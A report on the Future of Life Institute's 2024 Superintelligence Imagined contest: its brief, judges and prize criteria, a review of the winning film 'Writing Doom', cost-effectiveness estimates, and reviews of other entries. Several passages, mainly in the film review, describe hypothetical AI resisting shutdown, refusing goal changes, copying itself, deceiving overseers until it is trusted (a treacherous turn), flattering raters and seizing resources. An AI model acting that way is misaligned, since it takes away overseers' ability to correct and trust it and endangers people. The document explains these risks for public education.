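# The Future of Life Institute's 2024 Superintelligence Imagined contest and its winners

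## What the contest asked for and how it was judged

Superintelligence Imagined was a contest for creative works that explain superintelligence and its risks to the general public. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran it from 31 May to 31 August 2024 and received more than 180 entries. A panel of nine judges chose six winners, who shared $70,000, and seven honourable mentions, who received no money. The largest prize went to "Writing Doom", a short film by UK-based filmmaker Suzy Shepherd.

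FLI is a nonprofit that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting humanity. According to the launch announcement in FAD Magazine, it is best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported.

### The question and the argument behind it

Every entry had to help its chosen audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The brief in the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) defines a superintelligent system as one that performs better than even the most expert humans across "a very wide range of cognitive tasks". A chess program doesn't qualify, because it beats every human at only one task. The definition concerns only performance, so a system doesn't have to be conscious. Many weaker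 systems that outperform people by working together would also qualify.

FLI described two ways such a system might come about. Developers might build it from scratch with new training methods, or they might build a less capable system that can improve itself, a process known as recursive self-improvement. An AI system that is good at AI research makes a better version of itself, which is also better at research and makes the next improvement. If the rounds come quickly enough, they lead to what FLI called an intelligence explosion in its brief.

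FLI was concerned about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If people create agents more capable than themselves in every way, FLI wrote, humanity "should expect to lose control by default", which brings risks of disempowerment and possibly extinction. This argument also depends on misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals that differ from those its makers or humanity intended. A very capable system that pursued exactly the goals its makers intended would not obviously be a threat. But a system set to raise a company's profits, for instance, has a reason to resist shutdown, since it earns nothing once it is off. FLI left misalignment out of the brief's opening argument, so entrants had to find it in the recommended reading or supply it themselves.

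The brief also said that AI researchers see a 10% chance of such a system by 2027. That figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FLI acknowledged in a note that this differs slightly from its own definition. The survey's definition includes physical work and compares machines with human workers rather than the best experts. The combined forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Other respondents were asked about the full automation of all occupations, which sounds much the same, and their combined forecast was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, and FLI quoted only the 2027 date. Comparable forecasts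 now differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2050, assuming that this happens this century. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

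### Rules and timetable

Entry was free and open to people of any age anywhere in the world, although FLI could pay winners only in places where it could send money. Entries could be in any medium, physical or digital, as long as they were available online and had an English version. FLI expected videos, animations and infographics, and said it would particularly like to see games, graphic novels, fiction and digital exhibitions. In a launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Future of Life Institute (2024) also asked for ambitious teams with mixed skills and recommended the contest to students with a free summer.

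Teams of more than five needed FLI's approval, and a winning team had to divide the prize money among all its members. One person could submit several works, alone and as part of a team, but could win only one prize. Entrants could use AI-generated material where it improved the work, but had to disclose how and where they used it.

Entrants could not submit anything they had published before the deadline, and they had to keep their submissions from the public until FLI announced the winners. FLI then encouraged them to publish wherever they liked. Because no entry had yet had a public audience, the judges could only estimate how widely each might spread. FLI suggested, but did not require, that entrants research their audience, test a prototype and act on the feedback.

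Entrants kept the rights to their work and gave FLI a worldwide, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to host and distribute it. Works that FLI featured had to be free for visitors to its website, but anyone who hoped to sell the full version could offer a free demo instead. FLI agreed to keep the winners and honourable mentions online indefinitely, and it referred entrants in its 2025 contest, Keep The Future Human, to them for examples.

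The timetable left October for judging and set 25 October 2024 as the date for announcing the winners.

### Prizes, criteria and judges

FLI had planned five prizes of $10,000. It added a $20,000 grand prize for "Writing Doom", a film it thought was both entertaining and true to the contest's message. This brought the total to $70,000, shared among six winners.

The judges used three criteria. The first, which FLI considered the most important, was how effectively a work conveyed the risks of superintelligence to its intended audience. An entry that was weak here was "very unlikely to succeed", however good it was otherwise. The second was scientific accuracy and plausibility. Entries had to be consistent with the science of AI and its associated risks, or describe scenarios that could plausibly happen, because FLI thought an audience was unlikely to take the risks seriously if they were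 portrayed unrealistically. The third was accessibility and portability, which FLI described as a bonus for works that stay effective when they reach many people in many settings. An e-book would do better than a printed book, and a work available in several languages would do better than one available in a single language.

FLI published extracts from the judges' comments, but no scores or numerical weights for the criteria. The judges seem to have scored each criterion separately, because Justin Liang, one of the nine judges, remarked that a film's length of more than 34 minutes had reduced its "accessibility" score.

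FLI called the panel "leaders in the science and communication of AI risks". Going by the biographies on the Future of Life Institute's contest page, communication was the stronger side:

| Judge | Background at the time |
|---|---|
| Eddy Altmann | Chief technology officer of Creative Conscience, a nonprofit for socially minded creative work; physics graduate |
| Ben Cumming | Communications director of FLI |
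| Beatrice Erkers | Director of the Existential Hope programme at the Foresight Institute, which promotes beneficial technology |
| Alexis Harrell | Teaching fellow in AI governance at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation; researcher on AI ethics in healthcare |
| Justin Liang | Head of compliance for Google's hardware division, including responsible AI |
| Sofia Pires | Communications and brand strategist; writer on AI for a general readership |
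| Elise Racine | Artist and doctoral candidate at Oxford working on the governance and social effects of AI |
| Emily Schwartz | Strategic communications partner at Bryson Gillette; ran media strategy for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen |
| Nell Watson | Adviser on AI ethics and safety to several bodies; author of *Taming the Machine* |

None of the nine biographies gives technical AI research as the judge's main work. This hardly matters for the first and third criteria, and people who have run campaigns may well be better than machine learning researchers at judging whether a film will hold a general audience. It matters more for the second criterion, because such a panel can notice that an entry has sources and avoids obvious errors but is less likely to catch a subtle mistake about how AI systems learn. The panel was also not independent of the organiser, since Cumming worked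 for FLI.

The judging panel apparently changed after the launch. The announcement in FAD Magazine described Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI's executive director, as a "contest judge", but he is not on the final list.

### Earlier contests and the "world-first" claim

When it published the results, FLI described Superintelligence Imagined as a "world-first creative contest on the risks of advanced Artificial Intelligence". Two earlier contests are relevant to that claim, and FLI ran one of them.

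The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* of 2022 drew 144 teams from 44 countries and offered up to $100,000 in prize money. Entrants had to imagine a 2045 in which things had gone well and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, had existed for at least five years. The rules excluded major wars and global catastrophes. Each team submitted a timeline starting in 2022, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to a set of questions, and a piece in another medium, such as a video or a song. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the winners on 1 July.

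The 2022 contest was a creative contest about advanced AI but hardly about its risks, which came up only as problems that the imagined world had already solved. Its questions included how that world had kept AGI "safe and controlled" and how it had avoided arms races. The 2022 contest therefore doesn't contradict the "world-first" claim.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had changed its approach to the public considerably since its 2022 contest. When it announced that contest, it said it wanted hopeful visions because overly vivid pictures of a risk, like those in dystopian films, can make people react to the possibility of disaster and overlook its probability. FLI warned that people may then turn against the technology altogether, and it hoped the winning entries would give it positive messages to set beside the warnings. The 2024 brief asked for bold and creative explorations of the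 threat and did not repeat the caution about vivid depictions. By then FLI had publicly called for a pause in advanced AI development, so it may have been less worried about public opposition.

The second contest is stronger evidence against the claim. AI Fables, which an organiser announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, asked for short stories of up to about 6,000 words that would help readers understand unaligned AI or the risks of AGI. It offered prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500 and received between 33 and 40 submissions. Richard Ngo won first place with "The King and the Golem", a story about how hard it is to establish that anything deserves trust. AI Fables was far smaller than Superintelligence Imagined and took only fiction, but it was a creative contest on the risks of advanced AI and it came a year earlier. FLI's claim is therefore wrong, though it could perhaps have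 claimed the first such contest open to every medium.

### The objection that the brief was one-sided

Commenters on the 2022 announcement of the worldbuilding contest objected that the ground rules took a good outcome for granted, a complaint that also applies to the contest's successor. One compared the exercise to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. The commenter said the writers would make the virus milder and masks more effective than they really were, and that policy based on the stories would be bad.

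The 2024 contest made the opposite assumption. FLI told entrants that humanity should expect to lose control "by default", asked them how superintelligence might threaten humanity, and gave the most weight to how well they conveyed the risks. An entrant who had studied the question and concluded that the danger was small could hardly have won. On this view, the contest commissioned advocacy, and describing it as "educational" implied more balance than the rules allowed.

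The brief for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Superintelligence Imagined* contest conceded that not everyone agrees superintelligence is dangerous, and its reading list included three pieces on the other side. Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022) questions, among other things, whether advanced systems would pursue goals in the strong sense the argument requires. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that machines have no inborn drive to dominate because they never went through natural selection. David Krueger's 2019 list collects rules of thumb that lead sensible people to doubt the case for AI risk. The first two pieces address a question the brief skipped, which is why highly capable systems would have goals that conflict with ours. FLI also scored entries on accuracy, which should have counted against plain scaremongering.

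It is debatable how much this answers. FLI recommended the three pieces because an entrant's audience "may be sceptical", which presents them as objections for entrants to meet, not as arguments that might persuade them. Under the accuracy criterion, entries were to be consistent with the science of AI "and the associated risks", wording that treats the risks as established fact.

The survey behind the brief's 2027 figure, by Grace and colleagues, gives a rough check on what AI researchers believed. In it, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median respondent thought it about equally likely as not that the argument that AI doing AI research would speed up technological progress more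 than tenfold within five years was broadly right. These answers don't contradict FLI outright, since a researcher may expect a loss of control by default and also expect people to prevent it, but they fit the "might" in the contest's question much better than the "by default" in the brief.

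## The grand prize film, "Writing Doom"

"Writing Doom" is a 27-minute comedy about television writers who have to make an artificial superintelligence (ASI) the villain of their show's sixth season because its executives want one. The fictional show is a serious political drama about the British intelligence services. In a summary for the Future of Life Institute, Suzy Shepherd described the film as an introduction to the central ideas of AI safety for a broad audience.

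Jerry, the head writer, is a veteran who dislikes science fiction. Gail advises on technology, Anders studied international relations, and Mimi joined in the previous season. The newcomer, Max, is doing a PhD in machine learning and joined the writers' room because fans of the show who had read Max's fan fiction petitioned for it. An unofficial transcript, *Writing Doom* (2026), attributes some lines to the wrong characters, but Max and Gail clearly do most of the explaining while the others object.

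### A chess program as the villain

The writers first suggest biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and chatbots that take people's jobs. Max points out that none of these is a superintelligence. A story about weaponised AI has a human villain who uses the machine, whereas in a story about ASI, the ASI itself is the villain. One writer complains that such an enemy would be too easy to defeat, and Max replies that it would be impossible to defeat.

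Someone then objects that a machine can't want anything. Gail compares the ASI to our genes, which have no desires but affect the world in ways that get them copied, so "genes want to survive" is useful shorthand. An ASI could have goals in the same sense without being conscious.

To explain why an AI's goals would be bad, Max adapts the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth to make more of them. Max replaces the paperclips with chess and starts from Stockfish, a real chess program that no human can beat. Its makers want it to win, but Max says they actually build a system that maximises its probability of winning. Stockfish is too narrow for this to cause alarm, but a far more general system might work out that extra computing power and electricity would improve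 its chess, and take them from homes and hospitals. The internet would go down, food supplies would fail and millions of people would starve, even though harming them was not the program's goal.

Chess suits the argument better than paperclips do, because viewers already know of a machine that plays it better than any person. Max gets one detail wrong, though it doesn't affect the argument. He says that chess has more board states than the universe has atoms, which is true of possible games but not of board positions. There are fewer than 10^50 positions and roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

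When a colleague says that a chess program is unlikely to behave like this, Max considers kinder goals. An ASI that wants to cure cancer takes over the world's computers to test every drug compound, with the same result. Another writer proposes increasing happiness. When Max asks for a definition, the writer says "dopamine", and Max imagines a trillion caged rats on a constant supply of heroin.

Gail accepts that such a clever system would know what we meant, but says that this wouldn't help. She points out that we know sex evolved to produce babies, and we invented condoms anyway. Max adds that a chatbot has a fair idea of human values because it needs one to predict text, but that its only goal is prediction. This is a simplification, since developers then train chatbots on people's approval of their answers. Max mentions this training a moment later, describing it as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down,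 and says that it shows only how a system behaves while people are watching.

### Why switching it off may fail

One writer suggests turning the machine off when it starts stealing electricity. Max replies that it could act helpful until governments and businesses depended on it, then turn on them. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. When a colleague finds the idea contrived, Max compares it to a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and has to hire an adult to run it. All the candidates are smarter than the child, and the dishonest ones know to behave well during a trial period. The child may even prefer a dishonest candidate, because an honest one wouldn't allow ice cream for dinner every night.

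The ice cream example shows a worse problem than failing to detect bad intentions. The training itself may favour flattery if people reward a system for answers they like and can't always tell which answers are good for them.

The writers also object that a machine can't be evil. Gail replies that it only has to be indifferent to do harm, and borrows an example from Stephen Hawking. An engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded, the ants drown. Max has just argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with power, resources and control, so an indifferent system would have a reason to seek them even if that harmed people.

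Max argues that an ASI locked in an underground computer with no internet connection would eventually talk its guards into a mistake, as Einstein would if Neanderthals had imprisoned him. Gail makes the more practical point that nobody would lock it up. Companies already connect their models to the internet and let them run code, because an isolated system isn't much use.

The writers then play a game they use for plotting, in which one team makes moves for humanity and the other for the ASI. Humanity tries three moves:

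- **Reasoning with it.** The ASI refuses to let anyone change its goals, because new goals would not serve the ones it has. Gail says that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.
- **Changing its code by force.** It has already copied itself onto a million hard drives.
- **Cutting the power everywhere.** Max asks how anyone would persuade the whole world to switch off its electricity to fight an enemy that nobody can see.

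Characters complain twice that Max's side can't keep winning the argument by saying the ASI is cleverer. When asked how the ASI would kill everyone, Max admits to having no idea. Someone who plays the chess engine Stockfish knows that it will win, but not which moves it will make.

The chess comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the two sides in chess start with equal forces and even Stockfish loses if it begins with too few pieces. Humanity would begin with nearly all of them, since people run the power stations and the data centres. Max therefore needs the earlier argument about the five-year-old's company, that the ASI would hide its intentions until it had enough pieces of its own. The case for defeat depends on a long, unnoticed deception as well as on intelligence.

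Eventually Jerry phones the producers, who tell the team to drop the "super" and write a normal AI story. Max suggests setting the season in the present, when there is still time to prevent an ASI or at least delay it until people understand what they are doing. The others suggest a pause in the arms race, international cooperation and an attempt to build an ASI that is actually good.

### How the film treats doubt

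The writers' room gives Shepherd a natural reason to raise objections, because the characters need a story that works and keep finding problems with the one they have. A viewer who thinks "just turn it off" hears a character say so within minutes. As writers, the characters also want an enemy that heroes can beat after a struggle. Near the end, one of them says that stories have trained people to expect this, but that in real life people sometimes simply lose.

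The film gives much less room to informed disagreement. Max mentions that, according to some of the best counterarguments, researchers misunderstand how AI systems form goals, and admits that they have "basically no idea" how current systems do it. This is close to Katja Grace's objection in the contest's reading list, but the conversation immediately turns to mutually assured destruction. Max also says that the arguments are fuzzy, that experts' dates range from 2030 to 2070, and that it may never happen. The film presents uncertainty more openly than the contest brief did, but no character who knows the field argues that the danger is small.

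### What judges and viewers made of it

Eddy Altmann, one of the judges, told the Future of Life Institute that the characters' different perspectives helped the audience connect, and praised the production quality. Sofia Pires called the script "amazing", singled out the chess version of the paperclip maximiser, and also liked the account of how tools such as ChatGPT might develop into ASI.

FLI interviewed Shepherd on its podcast two weeks after the film came out. According to the listing for the episode, *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024), they spent about five minutes each on the film's humour and on concise writing, and more than eight on getting feedback, and also discussed alternative characters. These were practical matters for a film that had to be funny while fitting a dozen arguments into less than half an hour.

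The film went online on 24 October 2024, according to Pluimers's blog post *Writing Doom* (2025), which also reproduces some of the YouTube comments. One viewer called the five-year-old's hiring problem "a fantastic analogy". Another, who had worked on machine learning since long before the current boom, was delighted to hear familiar arguments made with wit. Pluimers chose comments that seemed interesting, and several came from people who already knew the subject, so they can't show what a typical viewer thought. In another blog post, *Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a viewer who found the film through YouTube's recommendations suggested it to people of any background because its only AI researcher "does not speak technical".

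### Reach and cost

The best-known estimate of the film's reach uses a method from Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wanted a common unit for comparing AI safety videos, like those that health economists use to compare treatments. They began with the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person, and multiplied it by three quality weights:

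views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience. A random person from the world's population scores 1, and a more influential audience scores higher. Qf measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. If one minute of Miles is worth two minutes of another video, that video scores 0.5. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants people to hear. Abramovitch and Chen divided the total by the net cost of production, which includes unpaid work at a market wage and subtracts any revenue.

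A commenter on the post applied the unweighted part of this calculation to "Writing Doom". The 27-minute film had 507,000 views, and if the average viewer watched a third of it, that is 507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. The commenter didn't know what the film had cost and used the $20,000 prize instead, which gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar.

The figures for the film's cost and the share of it that people watched are both guesses. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, thought Shepherd had spent less than $20,000 in cash, and possibly less than $10,000, but that the figure would be higher if it included her time. When Abramovitch and Chen had no data from a video's maker, they assumed that people watched 33% of it. Trazzi replied that viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but only 12% of his most-viewed podcasts.

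The view count is also out of date. Shepherd, in *development time for next film project*, a funding request that was online by mid-October 2026, put it at 1.2 million on YouTube, so more than half of the views came after the estimate. The results for different assumptions are:

| Views | Share watched | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 507,000 | 1/3 | $20,000 | 228 |
| 507,000 | 12% | $20,000 | 82 |
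| 507,000 | 1/3 | $10,000 | 456 |
| 507,000 | 1/3 | $70,000 (all the prizes) | 65 |
| 1.2 million | 1/3 | $20,000 | 540 |
| 1.2 million | 1/3 | $70,000 (all the prizes) | 154 |

Someone deciding whether to pay for a similar film needs the production cost, while someone judging the contest needs at least the whole $70,000 plus FLI's staff costs, and should also count the audiences of the other winners. Abramovitch later said in the discussion that Shepherd had sent her own numbers and that the film was now in the unweighted ranking, but did not post the numbers there.

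The film's 228 viewer-minutes per dollar is not directly comparable to the 150 to 300 that Abramovitch and Chen found for good channels, because their figure includes the quality weights and the film's does not. With weights of 4, 0.5 and 0.75, for example, the film's figure would be 342. If Qf were 0.2 instead of 0.5, it would be 137.

Some unweighted figures allow a rough comparison. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that paying to promote an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* gives a figure of about 120 for AI safety video, apparently without weights. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that its first two long videos cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of engagement, including staff time, or roughly 545 and 154 viewer-minutes per dollar. On most of the assumptions above, "Writing Doom" earned about as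 many viewer-minutes per dollar as professionally made videos on the same subject, and far more than paid promotion.

### Whether watch time is the right measure

Other video makers disputed both the data and the weights. Miles said Abramovitch and Chen had overstated his funding about threefold and left out his videos for another channel, which accounted for most of his audience's viewing. Trazzi's YouTube channel had an overall quality weight of 0.2, one-sixtieth of Miles's, although its second most-watched video was an interview with Miles.

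A deeper objection is that watch time doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind or did anything. Trazzi gave the example of a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI risk, using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. An animated video that ControlAI made with the much larger channel Rational Animations had about 1.4 million views but led to fewer emails. Trazzi attributed this to Siliconversations having devoted its whole video to the request.

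Abramovitch agreed that action was the goal, but defended watch time as a proxy for engagement and asked when anyone had last acted on a video of a minute or less. That is a fair objection to counting views alone, but it doesn't address the example of the emails, in which the video with far fewer views led to more action. Emails are a poor test of "Writing Doom", though, because the film has no call to action. The commenter who made the estimate thought the film had probably made AI risk a more respectable topic but was unlikely to have produced new safety researchers. Only a survey of viewers before and after they watched the film could test the first guess.

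### Shepherd's next film

Shepherd's next short film about AI, "Seat at the Table", had funding from FLI and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk. A girl called Eva visits her father's AI company and meets its flagship system, Liam, which she imagines as a polite and precocious child. The company's co-founder says the latest version is too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to wonder whether her father can control it. Shepherd made the film for people who don't know much about AI. Her early drafts focused on the risks, and she got stuck until she added a sense of wonder.

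When Shepherd released the film, she wrote that AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". The usual remedy is to show how good the future could be, but she said this did almost nothing for her. She wanted her next project to make preventing a disaster look attractive. The writers in "Writing Doom" begin to plan roughly that kind of season in the film's closing minutes.

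She also asked people to show "Seat at the Table" to acquaintances who knew little about AI and tell her how they reacted. She wrote that a film's effect was always hard to judge, and that viewers' anecdotes about "Writing Doom" had been extremely helpful.

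## The other five winners and the seven honourable mentions

Five other works won $10,000 each: a set of magazine covers, an interview with a leading AI researcher, an explainer for young people, a multimedia story and a graphic novel. Seven more received honourable mentions. For each work, the Future of Life Institute published a short summary by its makers and comments from two of the nine judges.

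### The five $10,000 winners

"6 Magazine Covers from the Future" is a poster series and website by Effct, a six-person American team. The covers show how magazines might report the rise of artificial superintelligence and the threats it poses. Effct wanted policymakers, technologists and the public to discuss alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human values. Each cover comes with a description and a list of works cited.

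Eddy Altmann thought the series showed how complex the issues are without overloading people with information. Emily Schwartz found the covers striking and slightly nostalgic, and thought they would be easy to translate, display at a large size or post on social media. That is a strength under FLI's third criterion, accessibility and portability, but it may be a weakness under the second, scientific accuracy. Someone who sees a cover on a wall or in a feed doesn't see the works cited, so they can't tell a researched scenario from an invented one.

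"How AI threatens humanity, with Yoshua Bengio" relies much more on who is speaking. Dr Waku, who runs a YouTube channel of the same name in Canada, interviewed Bengio and explained some of his ideas to the general public. Elise Racine said the video clearly explained misuse (people using AI to do harm), misalignment and loss of control, and that Bengio made it more credible. Viewers who can't assess a technical argument can still ask whether the person making it is likely to know. But equally eminent researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, co-wrote one of the sceptical articles on the contest's reading list. A viewer who accepts the risk only because of Bengio's reputation has no reason to believe him over LeCun.

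Altmann called the video "incredibly detailed and informative" but thought a series of short videos would probably work much better. Dr Waku writes in the summary that Bengio "would likely not have participated" without the competition. If so, the contest helped make the video possible by giving a well-known scientist a reason to talk to a YouTuber. But this is Dr Waku's guess about someone else's decision, in a summary written for the contest.

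Zeaus Koh in Singapore and Nainika Gupta in the United States made "Superintelligence: The End of Humanity or Our Golden Age?" for Young Asian Scientists, a youth-led studio that tries to make science accessible to young Asians. They explain what superintelligence is, how people might reach it and what might happen next, using LEGO stop-motion, animation and skits because the idea is so abstract. Beatrice Erkers liked the video's personal feel, an example involving a bird, and the constructive recommendations at the end. A judge whom FLI calls "Eleanor", presumably Nell Watson, found it detailed, funny and fairly well produced. The title gives equal weight to the end of humanity and a golden age, which makes it more balanced than the question FLI set.

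"The Great Plan" is a multimedia story by the German writer Karl von Wendt, who also composed the music. A president announces the Great Plan in a speech, and the audience is ecstatic. Some of the people who have to carry it out begin to wonder why it needs so many new data centres and why nobody may ask questions about it. The story is about people's inability to understand the decisions of a superintelligent AI.

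In "Writing Doom", the characters imagine an ASI that hides its intentions until nobody can stop it. Von Wendt's characters lose control differently. Alexis Harrell described how people may follow an ASI blindly because it promises them good outcomes. Harrell liked that the ASI's plan remains a mystery. This puts the audience in the same position as the characters, who have to decide whether to trust something they can't check. It also means von Wendt doesn't have to invent a plan that only a superintelligence could think of.

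Because of the mystery, though, a viewer may finish the story suspicious of the plan without learning why a superintelligence would want anything harmful. Sofia Pires praised the range of risks in the story: loss of control, surveillance, climate change, inequality and a shift to authoritarian rule. Human governments can cause most of these without AI, so someone new to the subject could take "The Great Plan" for a story about a secretive president.

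The graphic novel "ZARA MARS" is for high school and college students and their teachers. Marcus Eriksen wrote it, Alberto Hidalgo drew it and Vanessa Morrow designed the website. The story is set in 2052, as Captain Zara and her crew make the nine-month journey home from Mars. Through a "mindlink", Zara talks to the ship's artificial superintelligence, Sarvajña, whose name is Sanskrit for "all-knowing". The two discuss how superintelligence developed, whether its values can match ours, what malicious people or a rogue AI might do, and whether an AI could be benevolent or sentient. A discussion guide helps teachers use the book in class.

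Harrell admired the artwork and the guide, called the predictions "relatively accurate" and said that readers expect some sensationalism from a comic. This was a generous reading of the accuracy criterion. Pires found the story plausible but couldn't always tell which character was speaking. She also thought a general reader would need more explanation of protein folding (how a protein takes its shape, which AI can predict) and the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation).

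Confusion about who is speaking matters more here than in most comics, because when a human and an ASI discuss whether ASI is safe, the reader needs to know which of them is offering reassurance. Eriksen also made Sarvajña sentient, which FLI's definition of superintelligence doesn't require. Students could wrongly conclude that an AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious. "Writing Doom" carefully avoids that mistake, and a good class discussion could correct it.

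### The four explainer videos

Ramiro Castro, a writer and animator in the UK, made "A beginner's guide to Artificial Superintelligence and why it could threaten humanity" for people who know little or nothing about AI. Castro illustrates the danger with a superintelligent AI based on the footballer Lionel Messi. According to Racine, the example shows how an AI could wipe out humanity by pursuing its goals, without malice. Shepherd uses a chess program for the same purpose, and both examples start with a player the audience already knows is far better than they are. Racine wanted a few more examples. Justin Liang thought the film "superbly written", although the soundtrack reminded him of a commercial.

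"The Benefits and Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence", by Gavin Raffloer and Aaron Reslink, covers the history of AI, the idea of alignment, and ways in which an ASI might replace, outmanoeuvre or manipulate people. It ends with a call to action and links to groups that work on alignment. Raffloer and Reslink kept the video short to make it more accessible. Erkers was pleased that it lasted only nine minutes, but found it hard to imagine anyone watching to the end, and suggested adding colour to the illustrations. Watson liked the voiceover and the art, but thought the video needed more polish.

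Troy Bradley's "What Comes After the Human Era?" places superintelligence in the context of humanity's long-term past and future, and describes one of many possible futures in detail. Erkers liked this wide view, and Liang called the animations powerful. Both thought the video was too long. Liang also felt that the first-person interludes distracted from the narrative and that the voiceover sometimes skipped between concepts.

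The longest was the "Lethal Intelligence Guide (Part 1)", an 80-minute animated film by an anonymous maker who hopes to make existential risk "a dinner-time conversation in every household". The maker had produced part of it before the contest began, which the rules allowed for unpublished work. Altmann struggled to stay engaged, suggested splitting it into a series and wanted it to be more emotive. Watson called it a "labor of love" whose production values were good but not quite high enough for a feature film.

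### A short story and two games

"Beyond Control" is a short e-book in English and French for readers aged 16 to 25. Michael Backlund from Finland and Alexandra Sfez from France tell the story of four scientists who accidentally create an AI that advances rapidly towards superintelligence. The scientists are torn between wonder and terror, and have less and less time to decide what to do. The book shows the intelligence explosion described in FLI's brief from the scientists' point of view.

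Erkers said the story felt like children playing with a computer and found this a good analogy. Liang called it a balanced debate about harms and benefits, seen "through the lens of children". Both judges also liked the references, and Erkers was glad that the ending offered some hope. Backlund and Sfez followed FLI's advice on accessibility almost exactly by producing an e-book in two languages.

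In "Ctrl+Cmd", the player is a technology leader who directs a company's AI research. Players must make the company's AI more capable while balancing its effects on society, and reach a goal before their term ends (Santos, Locsin and colleagues, *CTRL+CMD*, 2024). They then see how their decisions affected the company and the world. Seven Sardines, a seven-person team from the Philippines, made the game for the contest, and its download page lists it as still in development.

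Erkers called the game an ambitious prototype, but said it was rather time-consuming and not good for people who don't usually play games. Santos and colleagues put the average session at a few minutes, so Erkers may have spent the time learning how to play. Liang found the game easy to use and gave it high marks for creativity and accessibility, but couldn't understand its "benefit to humanity" scores, which nearly all technological progress seemed to lower. Liang was "confused about the causal relationship between risks and harms".

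This is a serious problem for a game that makes an argument, because players learn how its world works by trying things and watching the scores. In FLI's argument, more capable systems lead to harm through misalignment and loss of control. A player who sees only rising capability and a falling score will probably conclude that technology is bad for people, which gives no reason to worry about superintelligence in particular. In a film, a character can explain the missing steps in a sentence or two. Game designers have to build them into the rules, perhaps by scoring capability and control separately, or tell players after each decision what went wrong. Seven Sardines may have meant progress to cause harm, since the game is about balancing progress against its effects, but players still need to see how that harm comes about.

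Jurgen Gravestein's "This Is Not A Game" is a quiz in the style of a retro video game. The online version is titled *Superintelligence* (2024). Players save humanity by completing four missions, on myths, risks, hopes and fears. There are 18 questions with three possible answers each. A wrong answer kills the player, who can then carry on from the same place. Harrell thought this encouraged people to learn from their mistakes.

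Some of the wrong answers are well chosen. One question is about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as power. Players choose between an AI that becomes evil, one that learns to use tools, and one that "seeks power as a means to an end". The evil AI is a common misunderstanding of the risk, and tool use is a reasonable guess from the name. Another question distinguishes deceptive alignment, in which an AI appears safe when it isn't, from an ability to persuade people or detect their lies.

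Other questions don't have one clear answer. Gravestein asks whether existential risk is about bad actors misusing AI, AI threatening humanity, or a post-truth era. The second is presumably the intended answer, but bad actors could also cause human extinction if AI helped them make a deadly enough weapon. Players must also say whether controlling a superintelligence will be challenging, impossible or easy. Researchers who have thought hard about the question disagree about whether it will be challenging or impossible, and a multiple-choice quiz can't show this well.

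Ben Cumming enjoyed the quiz format but wanted more explanation after each correct answer. Without it, a player can learn that instrumental convergence means seeking power but not why a machine would seek it, which the chess example in "Writing Doom" does explain.

### Which kinds of work won

The 13 works divide by medium as follows, using the labels on the contest page:

| Medium | Winners | Honourable mentions | Prize money |
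|---|---|---|---|
| Film or video | 3 | 4 | $40,000 |
| Multimedia story | 1 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Poster series and website | 1 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Graphic novel | 1 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Video game | 0 | 2 | $0 |
| Short story | 0 | 1 | $0 |

FLI labelled seven of the 13 works as film or video, and Harrell referred to an eighth, "The Great Plan", as a video. Three of the seven labelled works won money, as did three of the other six, so video had no clear advantage.

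A graphic novel won a prize, but neither of the two games did, although FLI had asked for both formats and games won in its 2025 contest. Two games are too few to show that the judges disliked the medium. If FLI had drawn the six winners at random from the 13 works, there would have been about a 27% chance that neither game won.

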